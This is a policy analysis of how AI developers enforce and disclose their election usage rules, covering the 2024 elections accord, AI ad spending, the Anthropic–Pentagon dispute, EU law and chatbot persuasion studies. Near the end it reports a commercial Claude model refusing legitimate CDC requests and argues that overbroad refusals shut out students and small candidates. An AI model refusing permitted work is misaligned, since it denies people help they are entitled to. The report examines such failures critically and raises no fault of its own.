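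Campaigns also began using AI to talk to voters directly. In July, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reported on bots made to sound like a candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described systems that could hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to persuade them. One user, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as a way to make more people feel heard.

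OpenAI banned campaign chatbots and Anthropic probably allowed honest ones, so whether such a system broke the developer's rules depended on which model it used. A voter who receives such a text cannot tell which model wrote it.

The best count of AI in political advertising has the same limitation. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election ads, identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made or AI-enhanced ads during the whole 2024 cycle. By May 2026, it had found 33 such ads, with about $20 million behind them. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total in early September at 164 ads and just under $80 million. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) put it at 220 ads and more than $137 million by mid-October. Better tracking might explain part of that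 increase, but surely not most of it.

The researchers found the ads through disclaimers, news reports, an ad-tracking firm and their own staff, who looked for signs of AI in the video. They consider the total an undercount. Only 27% of the 220 ads had a disclaimer about AI. The true share is probably lower, because ads with disclaimers are easier to find.

But the project doesn't record which company's tool made an ad, and a disclaimer needn't name it. Even if the tool were known, an AI-made ad wouldn't necessarily break the developer's rules. Anthropic, for one, allowed honest ads for candidates. Xinhua describes an ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". To decide whether it broke a usage policy, one would need to know which model produced it and whether that model's developer would treat the scene as deception or satire.

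The 220 ads also provide little evidence about the rule that the Post tested. The project covered broadcast and streaming television and digital advertising, and the ads it found cost an average of more than $600,000 each to run. It didn't include fundraising emails or text messages, which cost far less to send and are among the main things OpenAI forbids campaigns from producing with ChatGPT.

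## How much do AI developers disclose, and did they keep their 2024 election pledge?

In early 2024, most of what outsiders knew about how AI developers enforced their usage policies came from what the developers told one group of researchers. Klyman summarized the reports that fourteen companies had submitted to that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Ten companies described their enforcement in general terms, eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for those decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

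A count of zero could mean that nobody had misused Google's models, though that is hard to believe of such a large service. It could also mean that the models had blocked forbidden requests and Google saw no need to penalize the users, or that nobody was checking. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish usage policies mainly as public relations, because a policy costs them nothing if they don't invest in enforcing it. A company would have to publish evidence of enforcement to answer that suspicion.

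### Which developers disclose their enforcement?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. Five of these concern usage policies: whether the company discloses who may use its model, which uses it permits or prohibits, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether its rules differ by region. Every company earned the points for users and uses, so their scores on this topic differ only on the other three questions.

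| Developer | Usage policy points, out of 5 | Points for enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 |
| Google | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI therefore failed to disclose how it enforces its policy, how often it does so, or both. Meta disclosed neither. This may be partly because anyone can run its Llama models outside its control, but Meta also offers its own AI assistant on Facebook and Instagram. For its social media business, Meta does publish an enforcement report. Wan and colleagues based the usage policy questions partly on what platforms disclose, and they cite that report as their example.

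Meta, Google and OpenAI prepared their own submissions, so Meta's low score probably isn't an oversight by the researchers. Anthropic didn't prepare one, so the researchers compiled its answers from public sources. Its full marks mean it published some enforcement statistics, not that those statistics include a miss rate or that its enforcement is good. None of the five questions is specifically about elections.

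The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but they also made the test harder, with 55 new questions and only nine unchanged. Some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed, but the example given is about the computing power and energy used in training, not enforcement. Wan and colleagues also dropped the questions about appeals and reasons, so the Index can't show whether more companies now disclose these than the eight and seven, respectively, that Klyman reported.

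A newer review by the Partnership on AI examined what 13 developers disclosed about the effects of their models. It drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The Partnership rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest. It concluded that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The Partnership has ties to the industry that give it little reason to exaggerate the companies' failings. Meta told a US senator that it was a founding member, and OpenAI and Microsoft reported giving it grants, according to company statements collected by the Brennan Center.

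### What bans and case reports leave out

Even a company that publishes enforcement statistics may reveal little about its accuracy. Suppose a developer reports that it banned 1,000,000 accounts in six months, received 50,000 appeals and restored 2,000 accounts. The 0.2% of bans it reversed would include only the mistakes that someone appealed and the company admitted. Many users would open another account instead of appealing. Facebook restored only about 1% of the ads it had removed as undeclared political ads, although researchers judged more than half of the removals in a US sample to be mistakes.

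The million bans would also cover everything from spam to fraud, so a reader couldn't tell how many involved elections. The reader would have no good way to compare the bans with total usage either. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

Unlike a count of bans, a good case report can show how an operation used a model and what exposed it. OpenAI publishes accounts of covert influence operations it has disrupted, and Anthropic described several networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites when it revised its policy in 2026. TikTok planned similar reports on covert operations after signing the 2024 election accord, according to a tracker by Just Security.

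But the company can report only operations it caught, and it chooses which of those to describe. If it describes 20 operations and 25 existed, it missed at most 20%. If 200 existed and it caught only those 20, it missed 90%. The report could look the same in both cases. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, because careless operators are easier to catch and a foreign government's campaign is more newsworthy than a consultant's mass mailing.

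Two companies could estimate the total number of operations by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose a developer finds 20 operations, a platform finds 30, and ten appear on both lists. The developer has found a third of the platform's operations. If it found the same share of all operations, there were about 60, and it missed two-thirds of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimated miss rate will be too low if the companies share tips or tend to catch the same careless operators, because either would increase the overlap between the lists.

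### Eight pledges and no penalty

Sharing tips was one of the things companies promised to do in the AI Elections Accord. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and the number of signatories later reached 27. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and X, along with companies that had a smaller role in elections, such as the chip designer Arm. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists the eight pledges:

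- develop technology to limit deceptive AI election content, such as watermarks and other marks of origin
- assess AI models for election risks
- detect deceptive content on their services
- respond to it, for example with labels or removal
- share tools and good practice with other companies
- be open with the public about their policies and actions
- consult civil society groups and experts
- educate the public

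The accord had no penalty for breaking a pledge, no duty to report and no benchmarks for measuring progress. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* noted that the accord's vagueness had probably helped attract such different companies. Meta's Nick Clegg said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies". A chip designer and a video platform do need different rules, but each company could have kept its own and still reported its results in a common format.

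The accord also covered less than the companies' own usage policies. It addressed only deceptive content, so a developer could keep all eight pledges while letting campaigns use its model to write honest fundraising emails that its own policy prohibited. When the accord was announced, the Brennan Center criticized it for having no plans to deal with AI-generated text. The center also pointed out that about half of the signatories had made many of the same promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and that nobody could judge how well they had kept them.

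The Brennan Center asked each company to publish a report at least once a month covering, among other things, how often it blocked users from creating election-related content, how many moderators it employed, and which languages they spoke. Three months after the companies signed the pledge, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers still hadn't seen enough concrete action.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

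A year after the signing, the Brennan Center compared the companies' statements with the eight pledges. The companies had had three chances to report their progress:

- In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner wrote to signatories, and 85% of companies gave him some information.
- The accord's own website published updates in September 2024, in AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, but fewer than half of the companies contributed.
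- In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information, and 12 replied.

The companies addressed, on average, only about two-thirds of their commitments at each of three opportunities. The researchers rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and kept a company's best rating from the three.

OpenAI received the top rating on all eight pledges, while X fully met one, partly met four and failed to meet three. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but didn't explain what those teams did. It also didn't contribute to the September update or answer the Brennan Center.

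These ratings measure how well companies described their work. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted every claim without checking it against outside information. They also rated a pledge as not met when a company gave no information about it, which accounted for 65.5% of all "not met" ratings. A company that did good work but didn't report it would therefore score badly, while one that did little could score well by describing it in detail.

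OpenAI certainly reported more than Anthropic, but it's much less clear that it did more. Anthropic fully met four pledges, partly met three and failed to meet one, which looks far worse than OpenAI's record. But OpenAI's first two reports were rated "not met" on assessing models for election risks. It earned the top rating only in December, when it listed measures such as general safety testing by outside groups. Anthropic had already published its method for testing election risks specifically. Anthropic lost credit on the first pledge partly because it described no tools for tracing where AI-made content came from, although its main model produced only text, which the accord didn't really address. It was also marked down for failing to mention public education, and it didn't reply to the center's December request.

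Openness is the pledge that outsiders can judge most directly. The Brennan Center considered it relevant to 23 of the 27 companies and judged that six met it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok), eight partly met it and nine didn't. But the standard was modest. OpenAI got the top rating for its reports about covert operations and the documents it publishes with new models, not for figures like those the center had requested a year earlier.

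The companies have a stronger defense on the election itself. Frazier (2025) argues in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* that AI companies' policies helped safeguard the 2024 elections. The Brennan Center accepts that no direct evidence shows AI-generated disinformation changing the outcome of a major election, but it points to other damage, such as faked robocalls, and thinks the interference in 2024 was probably only the beginning. Effective safeguards could explain the lack of a known effect on outcomes, but so could a small number of serious attempts or voters who were hard to fool. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many people tried to make deceptive content and how often they succeeded.

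### An earlier set of promises

Wan and colleagues cite a similar assessment by Wang and colleagues, who looked for public evidence that companies were keeping their promises to the Biden administration. They found the least evidence for the promise to protect model files from theft. Of the 16 companies that had signed, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

The 2025 Index found more disclosure, with eight of its 13 developers describing how they protected their models. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new disclosures that the Index itself had prompted. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so their figures don't measure a trend. But the results suggest that companies will sometimes publish information if someone asks a precise question and publishes the score. The 2024 Index also prompted developers to disclose new information, on an average of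 16.6 of its 100 questions, and several explained for the first time how they enforced their usage policies.

This kind of pressure depends on companies' willingness to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted submitted reports. A year later, only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said it wasn't really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Scores also give the largest companies a limited incentive to disclose. The 2025 Index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

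### The 2024 recommendations two years later

In July 2024, Harper, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, recommended ways for developers to enforce and report on their election rules. By 2026, the main developers had followed the easier recommendations more closely than the harder ones.

| Recommendation | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| Let users report answers that break the rules | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offered this in July 2024 |
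| Let users appeal enforcement decisions | Eight of 14 developers disclosed in 2024 whether they did; the 2025 Index didn't ask |
| Enforce election rules all year | OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply all year, but testers found lapses at ChatGPT in August 2023, January 2024 and summer 2026 |
| Keep dated versions of the rules | Anthropic does; in July 2024, Google and Meta didn't for Gemini and Llama |
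| Report violations, error rates and team composition, at least quarterly in major election years | OpenAI counted rejected image requests after the 2024 election; Anthropic published test scores in April 2026 |

Harper wanted appeals because even an accurate classifier will block some legitimate requests, such as one from someone researching historical political movements. An appeal can correct the mistake and show the developer what its classifier gets wrong. Harper also wanted people to be able to report apps that outside companies build on a developer's model. Otherwise, a voter who received a dishonest message from a campaign's chatbot might only be able to report it to the campaign itself.

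Year-round enforcement depends partly on keeping an up-to-date list of candidates and officials, which a developer needs to recognize a request about a state senate candidate. According to Harper, Meta devotes substantial resources to such lists, and maintaining them is a full-time job. OpenAI's election "war room" in October 2026 is consistent with the recommendation to enforce policies year-round, since Harper also called for extra staff during campaigns. It is less clear what happens to enforcement when the extra staff leave. About two months before the midterms, ChatGPT began refusing *The Washington Post*'s request for texts aimed at mothers. Either the newspaper's test or the approaching election could explain the change, and repeating the test outside election season would help to tell which.

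The companies have disclosed the least about error rates. Harper asked for the number of requests that broke the rules and the accuracy of classifiers and refusals. OpenAI gave only a count of rejected image requests, and Anthropic's test scores cover prompts the company chose, not requests from actual users.

Harper advised banning campaigning for now and setting public goals for eventually allowing ethical political uses. OpenAI has kept its ban and Anthropic has lifted most of its own, but neither tied its decision to a specific public goal of this kind.

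### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Privacy is the best reason for a developer to withhold information, but it doesn't justify withholding totals. People tell chatbots things they would never post publicly, and Klyman warns that enforcing a usage policy may already require a company to monitor conversations closely. Giving those conversations to outsiders would add to the privacy risk. Publishing the number of accounts banned for sending campaign texts, however, wouldn't normally identify anyone. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, so a company can evidently describe how people use its model without publishing what individuals wrote.

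Calculating a miss rate is more intrusive, because someone has to look for violations among conversations that raised no suspicion. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks an election rule, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten violations. If the company had missed four of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. Reviewers could get a better estimate by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for this, but they would still have to read many innocent people's chats.

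Harper suggested that users could donate their conversations to researchers, either through the company or with a browser extension like the one Facebook blocked in 2021. Donations would avoid much of the privacy problem because people would choose to take part. They would reveal wrongful refusals better than missed violations, since a user whom ChatGPT refused to help with a speech has far more reason to donate the conversation than a campaign that broke the rules.

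Developers can also argue that disclosure helps people evade the rules. This argument is convincing for lists of forbidden words, the score at which a classifier blocks a request, or the clues that link one account to another. It is much weaker for an overall error rate, because people can't learn from it which requests get through. A breakdown by language might help them find the weakest safeguards, but a company could publish that after the election, once it had tried to fix the problem.

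Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft. If they can do that safely, they can probably also describe in general terms how they enforce their election rules.

Other reasons are more self-interested. Wan and colleagues note that reporting a model's risks could expose its developer to lawsuits. The first developer to publish a miss rate would probably also look worse than competitors that published nothing, as Facebook did when its ad archive revealed more than its rivals' archives.

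Outsiders can test the models themselves instead of relying on company figures, but a tester who asks for forbidden campaign material may be breaking the usage policy. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against this kind of research. Better tests carry a greater risk of enforcement, because measuring a refusal rate requires repeating a forbidden request many times, which could be indistinguishable in OpenAI's monitoring from a campaign's repeated attempts.

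## Which differences between platforms and AI developers change the forecast?

In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and critics accused the company of bias against conservatives. Facebook had faced similar accusations for almost a decade. Appel uses the episode to argue that AI developers have inherited the platforms' problems. Both industries moderate content, use software whose decisions are hard to explain, and attracted large investments before regulators caught up.

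Carozza and Nossel (2025) make a similar case in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, calling AI companies' content policies "paper-thin". Meta AI's use policy was just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for Meta's social media services. They expect brief bans on "impersonation" and "disinformation" to raise the same questions of interpretation that platforms had to work through. OpenAI's use of "scaled" without a definition supports their point. They have a stake in the argument because they are members of Meta's Oversight Board, an example of the outside oversight they recommend.

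Both essays make a good case that the problems are similar. But AI developers have different tools, customers and legal duties, so they may handle those problems better or worse than platforms did.

### Acting before anyone sees the result

Platforms mostly moderate posts after users publish them, while a model can refuse before the content exists. This gives AI developers an advantage with election rumors, which may do their damage within hours.

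Developers can also change what their models produce instead of refusing a request. On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that requests for images of election interference would yield cartoonish illustrations instead of realistic pictures. A viewer is less likely to mistake a cartoon of ballot stuffing for evidence, whereas a platform that labels a realistic fake leaves the picture unchanged. Mistakes also do less harm, because a satirist whose request the software misclassifies still gets a usable drawing. OpenAI gave no figures on how often the software recognizes such requests.

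Early control therefore lets AI developers enforce their policies more reliably than platforms can, mainly where the content itself is the problem. It helps much less with a campaign email, whose text may be identical to that of a permitted speech.

Privacy makes the forecast for transparency worse. Journalists could find rule-breaking posts on Facebook, but a chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the companies that handle it. Appel points out that even the user may not notice moderation. A deleted post is easy to notice, whereas a model usually gives some answer and needn't explain that a rule shaped it. People who don't notice a mistake won't appeal it or tell a reporter, and publicity was one of the few things that clearly improved Facebook's enforcement.

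Chatbots are easier to test than platforms in one respect, since anyone can type a forbidden request and see how the chatbot responds. But the same request can get different answers, which Appel notes makes chatbots harder to audit. Tests also can't show what real campaigns are doing. OpenAI has previewed a public tool that checks whether an image came from its products but has no equivalent for text messages.

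### When another company runs the service

Facebook operates its own platform, but AI developers often sell access to their models through other companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control a developer may then have. The case concerned the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners.

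Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored requests for risk, which couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

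Few customers are as secretive as a military, so this is an extreme case, but a milder version could arise in politics. Suppose a consulting firm builds a texting product on a developer's model and sells it to 200 campaigns. The developer may see one business customer with a lot of traffic and not know which campaigns are behind the requests. It could require the firm to identify its clients and police them, but it would then depend on the firm to be honest, much as Facebook depended on its advertisers. Resale makes enforcement less reliable and adds another company whose records outsiders can't see.

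The problem is greater with open-weight models, because the developer has no role after releasing them. The closest parallel in social media may be Mastodon, a network where communities run their own servers and set their own moderation rules. But posts on a lax Mastodon server with few users reach few people, while someone who writes a message with an open-weight model can text it to voters or post it on Facebook.

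Open-weight models can also distort enforcement statistics. If campaigns that expect a refusal from ChatGPT switch to an open-weight model, OpenAI's miss rate could fall while voters receive just as many of the messages OpenAI forbids.

### ChatGPT starts selling ads

When Appel compared the two industries in 2024, most social media companies relied on advertising, while the leading AI companies leaned toward subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" that year, but OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was expanding to 89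 countries.

OpenAI still depends on ads much less than Facebook does. The August rate works out to less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI describes advertising as "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies and developers.

Because OpenAI runs ads, it has some of the same incentive as the platforms to keep people engaged, and refusing requests can drive people away. But campaigns that break the usage policy bring in little money. Even the Republican National Committee had paid OpenAI only about $9,700, so the company could close many campaign accounts without losing much revenue.

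The ads matter more for a different rule, OpenAI's promise not to run political ads "this cycle". To keep that promise, OpenAI has to identify political ads among those its 100,000 advertisers submit, and it faces the same questions about oil companies and carbon taxes as Twitter did. The platforms' record is a direct precedent here because they had to do the same job. Political ads got past TikTok's ban, and thousands of ads that were probably political ran on Facebook during its 2020 pause. Unless a company that bans political ads keeps an archive of all its ads, outsiders would have trouble finding the political ones it missed.

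OpenAI's rules on ads are also changing quickly. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company had changed them four times since March. In January, OpenAI had promised that ads wouldn't appear near sensitive or regulated topics, such as mental health. Allowing some health advertisers doesn't necessarily break that promise, because an ad for vitamins can appear beside a conversation about cooking. Still, a company that revises its rules this often could easily start accepting political ads before 2028.

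*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that advertising will have a corrupting influence beyond the ads themselves. It cites reporting that Facebook continued to allow fraudulent ads after learning of the harm, and warns that users can't tell whether ChatGPT's answers subtly favor an advertiser. OpenAI says it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers. The center offers no evidence that OpenAI has broken this promise, but argues that outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

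### The Pentagon dispute

Platforms loosened many of their election rules as political pressure on them grew. In 2026, AI developers came under heavier pressure from the US government, though over military uses rather than elections.

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human involvement. Its policy for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

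Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought today's models weren't reliable enough for weapons. The department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke a law that would force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

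The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

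The government had a serious argument that elected officials are responsible for the military and that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with an operation once soldiers depended on its product. A divided appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A month earlier, the federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under another law. It found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and that Anthropic had no access to its models once a national security system was running them.

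On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out domestic surveillance and some uses in weapons. On March 2, OpenAI added wording that explicitly barred deliberate surveillance of Americans through commercially purchased data, one of Amodei's main concerns. OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it would run the models in the cloud with its own classifiers and involve staff with security clearances.

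The limit on weapons is weaker than it may sound, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government couldn't loosen the limit by changing them later.

Outsiders couldn't confirm how strict the agreement was. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document, released through a lawsuit, that included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

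Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the prediction that AI companies will give way whenever a government pressures them. None of the platforms' decisions on election rules described so far harmed a company as much. But Anthropic gave way on most of its restrictions and kept only the two it considered essential, saying that dropping such limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A ban on fundraising emails is unlikely to matter as much to any developer. Anthropic had already dropped most of its campaigning ban in 2025 after users complained.

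Other developers also learned from the dispute what they could lose by holding out and how easily a customer can go elsewhere. By August 31, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On balance, the dispute makes it seem more likely that a company under pressure will roll back rules it considers optional.

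AI developers may also be more exposed to accusations of partisanship than platforms were. Appel found no evidence that social media companies had been biased against conservatives, but cited several studies in which language models gave left-leaning answers. If a developer enforced its rules mainly against Republican campaigns, critics could cite those studies as evidence of bias even if every decision was correct. Fear of this criticism could make a developer reluctant to enforce its rules at all.

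Political spending makes this problem worse. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that supports candidates who favor light national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Platforms also lobbied over regulation, as Facebook did over the Honest Ads Act. But when a company or its executives spend heavily on elections, a candidate whose account the company closes has reason to suspect the decision. No AI developer publishes enough good data on its enforcement to answer that suspicion.

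### What happened when promises became law

The EU has turned some of the platforms' voluntary promises into duties. Its Digital Services Act applies most strictly to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. The table compares their other duties with what the EU AI Act and US federal law require of a company that sets rules for its users.

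| Must the company... | Digital Services Act (largest platforms and search engines) | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclose its rules? | Yes, publicly | Yes, to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model | No |
| enforce them? | Yes | No | No |
| have outsiders audit its enforcement? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| give researchers data? | Yes, with conditions | No | No |

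The law has let outsiders see more, as the ad archives that Mozilla tested show, but it hasn't guaranteed good enforcement. Romania annulled a presidential election in December 2024, and Calabrese and Müller (2025) conclude in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World* that the episode showed platforms had done too little to assess and reduce risks at the national level. The episode also revealed weaknesses in TikTok's video recommendation software. Some governments were slow too. In May 2025, the European Commission took five member states to court for failing to set up or properly empower their national regulators.

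Regulators can nonetheless fine companies for ignoring the law, whereas they could not have fined Twitter for quietly dropping a voluntary rule in 2021. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for faults in its ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

The Act fits ChatGPT awkwardly because lawmakers wrote it mainly for services that distribute users' content and for search engines. ChatGPT's web search is the part most likely to qualify. OpenAI reported that the feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. The strictest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. Even then, duties for a search engine would affect what ChatGPT tells voters more than whether a campaign uses it to write emails.

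The AI Act covers the models themselves, and its list of high-risk systems includes software intended to influence how people vote. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't intended for that, even if a campaign uses it that way. Calabrese and Müller want the EU to interpret the list more broadly so that it explicitly covers AI systems designed to influence elections.

The EU's law on political advertising had a larger effect, leading Google and Meta to decide to stop selling political ads there. From October 2025, the law required political ads to carry labels showing who paid, how much, and whether the ad was targeted, and it restricted targeting with personal data. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the law took effect, and Meta announced the same decision in July 2025. Both said the rules were too uncertain and too hard to apply.

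The companies' complaint had some basis, though critics could take their withdrawal as proof that they liked transparency only while it was voluntary. Even specialists often disagree about which ads are political, and a platform that can't reliably identify them has good reason to fear the new law's fines of up to 6% of annual revenue. The companies still face this difficulty after withdrawing, because they have to recognize political ads in order to reject them.

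AI developers might respond to a binding law in a similar way. If a law penalized them for failing to enforce their own usage policies but let them choose what the policies said, the easiest response would be to write shorter policies. OpenAI could drop its campaigning ban and would then have no such ban to enforce. A duty to report on political uses would be harder to avoid.

American law gives AI developers different incentives than it gives platforms. Calabrese and Müller explain that the Supreme Court treats content moderation as expression, so the Constitution makes it very hard for the government to dictate how platforms moderate. According to Carozza and Nossel, legal experts largely agree that chatbots won't get the protection from lawsuits that Section 230 gives platforms, because the company's own model produces the words.

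The threat of lawsuits is a reason to expect AI developers to do better than platforms, but only on some rules. It encourages developers to prevent falsehoods about real people, because a candidate whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime might sue. It gives them almost no reason to enforce a ban on campaigning, because nobody has an obvious reason to sue when a campaign uses ChatGPT to write an honest fundraising email.

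New laws may not fill that gap. More than half the states restrict deceptive AI-made content about elections, but these laws mostly apply to the people who make or distribute it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a national approach he hadn't yet specified. OpenAI supports two federal bills. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidance for election offices. Neither would require OpenAI to enforce its campaigning ban or report on it.

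### Would better enforcement change anything?

A skeptic could accept that enforcement will be poor and still doubt that it matters. Deceptive AI content had no proven effect on the outcome of a major election in 2024. The evidence on political ads is also reassuring. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram Before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to remove political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the vote. Among about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarized they were, which candidate they favored or whether they voted.

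That is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary political ads on these platforms easily sway voters. It is weaker evidence about deceptive ads, which may have been a small part of what users saw. Most of the presidential ads targeted the candidates' own supporters, who were already largely persuaded. People who saw no ads in the experiment could also still hear the same messages elsewhere in the campaign.

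Conversations with chatbots seem to be more persuasive than ads. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 candidates with a chatbot that argued for one of them. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political ads. Most people who move a few points on such a scale still prefer the same candidate, so this doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their votes. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, around ten points.

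*The Levers of Political Persuasion With Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive by testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Special training, and instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence, made the models considerably more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

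Participants in both studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, but many voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot or close it after one message. The effect in a real campaign would depend on how many undecided voters were willing to talk to one. Still, a campaign can hold huge numbers of these conversations cheaply, so the small effects of ads are a poor guide to what chatbots could do.

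The results also suggest which rules deserve the most effort. If tailoring makes messages little more persuasive, Anthropic's decision to drop its ban on personalized messages matters less for persuasion than critics of targeting might fear, though privacy is a separate objection. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots covers a more powerful method than tailoring. Anthropic's rule that political content must be truthful does too, if the most persuasive models are also less accurate.

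### The cost of refusing too much

Strict enforcement can also do harm. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, Anthropic worked promptly with its partners to fix the problem after learning of it. A federal agency can get a company's attention quickly, but a student researching voter suppression or a first-time school board candidate probably can't.

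A model's refusal also comes earlier than a platform's removal of a post. A writer whose post Facebook deletes still has the text and can publish it elsewhere, but someone who relies on a chatbot to work out an argument, translate it or put it into good English may never produce the text if the chatbot refuses. This matters most for people who can't afford to hire help.

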